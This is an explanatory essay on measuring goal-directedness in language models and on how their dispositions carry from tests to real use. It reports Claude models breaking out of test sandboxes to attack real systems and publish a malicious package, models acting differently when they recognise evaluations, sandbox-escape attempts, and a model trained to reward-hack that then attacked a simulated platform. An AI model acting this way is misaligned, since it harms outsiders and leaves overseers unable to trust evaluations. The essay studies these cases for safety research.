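In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a model's actions with what they could read from its internal workings. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it a text map of a grid showing the walls, its position and a goal square, and asked it for one move at a time. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like.

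On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the model's moves lay on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. The share was 100 per cent in open grids and 67 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to have relied on a habit like the CoinRun agent's habit of heading right.

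Useless objects influenced the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door but the key remained, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The effect is smaller than it may seem from the 75 per cent figure, because about half of all random steps would also bring the model closer to the key.

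In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs in these grids and 76 per cent in matching grids without a key. With about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers what each square of the grid contained. The better type of probe was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was much worse at finding walls.

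The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against the map that the probe had recovered. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Evidence of this kind could separate a system's goals from its errors, which behaviour alone can't do.

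The 58 per cent result is less clear than it looks. Some of those moves will have been right by luck, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The real grid also explained the model's moves better overall, with an average of 87 per cent of all moves right on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the recovered map. The researchers attribute this to the blurry positions of the model and the goal. When they allowed several possible positions for each, the recovered maps explained more moves than the real grid did, but the extra positions also make it easier for any move to count as right.

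Other probes tested for plans by predicting the model's moves from its activations. Just before the model answered, they predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model began its written reasoning, they predicted the next move correctly only 42 per cent of the time, but they predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about what the model would do several steps later.

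A model may contain information that it doesn't use. The researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The prompt in this study also stated the goal. Finding an unstated goal would be harder, because the researchers would have to know what to train their probes to look for.

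### By-products and vestiges of training

Nobody rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for collecting useless keys in these grids. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't fully suppress this association. If so, the model's tendency to go for keys is a by-product, like the human chin. Someone who thought the model had a goal of collecting keys would predict a rate far above 17 per cent.

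The machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra argues that structures in a trained network may be vestiges, meaning that they were useful early in training but no longer are. Someone who studies only the finished network could easily invent a function for them.

Image classifiers provide evidence for this. Many contain units that respond mainly to one class of image, such as dogs. Ranadive and colleagues found in 2023 that these units appear early in training and then mostly recede. Preventing them from forming early on harmed training, but suppressing them later had little effect on accuracy.

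Goals can persist in a similar way, as they did in Brown and Young's maze agents. But the agents that kept favouring blue objects saw none in their second stage of training, so that stage could not have taught them to ignore blue. A language model's later training covers far more situations and has more chances to change what the model learned earlier. Even for the maze agents, the order of training mattered little on average.

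### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to find a piece of hidden data by attacking a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside computers installed it. Another attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target.

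In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have believed that the real targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

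It now judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way, by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been reckless in trying to finish the task. It called the incidents serious and the behaviour misaligned, but thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence.

In a sealed simulation, a model that tries to finish the exercise by any means behaves just like one that tries to finish it without harming outsiders, because there are no outsiders to harm. Anthropic could distinguish between these two descriptions only by changing the situation, so it edited the records of the incidents and let the models continue from the edited versions.

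Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident by itself, and the copies took 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

If Mythos 5 had acted as it did because it believed nothing was real, changing that belief should have changed its actions. Anthropic tested this by adding evidence that the internet was real just before the model settled on its plan. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, stayed at about 45 per cent.

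But some warnings did stop the model, so it would also be wrong to say that it simply didn't care. A single line stating that the machine it had reached was on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by that route, although in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to leave everything outside the task alone stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. Describing Mythos 5 as careful or reckless would miss that how often the same reminder worked depended on how recently the model had read it.

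Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the similar name, responded to different information. It had recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. In continuations from the unedited record, it accessed the real system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding proof that the company had existed for years left this rate at about 67 per cent. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the people running the test cut the rate to zero.

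The experiments have weaknesses. The continuations started partway through an attack, so the models may have carried on partly because they were already attacking in the record. Anthropic also relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Where the bias came from

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models may therefore conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. This resembles an evolutionary trap, because signs that usually indicated a simulation in training would have misled the model on the real internet, much as polarized light misleads a mayfly on a road.

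The analogy is loose. One plain sentence stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package, but nobody can tell a mayfly that it has landed on a road. Selection also favoured the mayflies' response, whereas Anthropic found little sign that training had favoured Mythos 5's. In certain simulated computer tasks, Mythos 5 used the fact that the setting was simulated to excuse a reckless or dishonest act in 0.65 per cent of episodes early in reinforcement learning, and this fell to 0.14 per cent late in training.

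Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it did find that training on tasks that teach limits reduces it. In some of these tasks the job is impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting that. Anthropic trained a copy of a midway version of Mythos 5 on these extra tasks, then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The midway version averaged 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the copy with the extra tasks averaged 2.8. Anthropic had left such tasks out of the finished model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now thinks this was a mistake.

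Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained them, so their improvement was largely a by-product of other changes to training. Opus 5 had averaged 4.4 early in its training by reward, which means that at least this early tendency didn't persist as a vestige.

### Tests that a model recognizes

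Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test, but models also increasingly recognize real tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

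A model can consider that it is in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so a more relevant figure is how often recognition of a test is connected to a concrete choice. Anthropic found this connection in 43 per cent of transcripts when it examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses this figure but objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

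Good behaviour in a recognized test is weak evidence because very different models can produce it. Suppose one model cheats in 2 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 40 per cent otherwise, while another always cheats in 3.5 per cent. If the first model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time during testing, both will cheat in about 3.5 per cent of test tasks. If it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of tasks after release, it will cheat in about 38 per cent of them. Running the same test more often would measure the 3.5 per cent more precisely but would not help tell the models apart. Such a test does not distinguish "behave well" from "behave well when someone is testing you", just as the training levels in CoinRun did not distinguish "get the coin" from "run to the right".

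Recognising a test can affect successive versions of one model quite differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent in the earlier Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single kind of task. Still, results from Fable 5.1 alone would have given little reason to expect such a large effect in the next version.

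Models may also behave worse when they identify a situation as a test. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated. These models might do less harm in the real world than in the test, or they might mistake the real world for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether training or awareness of the tests explains the improvement.

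The same uncertainty applies to reassuring results. UK AISI found that two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, didn't spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized that they were being evaluated.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The models could not reliably distinguish records of these tests from records of real use. That makes the results more informative, but all four models were older than Mythos 5.2, and later models may be able to recognize the same tests.

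### When a disposition carried over

A model's behaviour in simulation sometimes matches its behaviour outside. Mythos 5 was responsible for the incident that worried Anthropic most, and it also did worst when the company simulated a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution. It took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs.

AISI had a separate incident with the same model, this time in a test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 again frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated.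 It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

These matches are good evidence that the incidents weren't flukes, but the researchers built the simulations afterwards to resemble what had already happened. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

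Results from one simulation may not carry over even to another simulation. Anthropic also gave its models coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise and how often it tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks.

| Claude model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Tried to leave sandbox in coding tasks |
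|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5 did badly on both the hacking exercises and the coding tasks, but the correlation between the two rankings of the eight models is zero. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order, because the results depend on details of how its automated auditor runs each scenario. But Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises and never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks, so calling it "reckless" or "cautious" from one test would have poorly predicted its behavior in the other.

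Anthropic deliberately created a disposition that generalised further beyond its training environments. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged it to exploit flaws in how they scored its work. It then put this version and eight ordinary models through a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the ordinary models attacked the simulated platform, but the specially trained one did in 38 per cent of runs. Its training rewards gave some warning of this, although attacking another company is a much bigger step than cheating on a task.

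Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model writes that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test the model recognizes may disappear outside it, but a model that harms people whenever it decides they are simulated is dangerous wherever it could mistake real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet.
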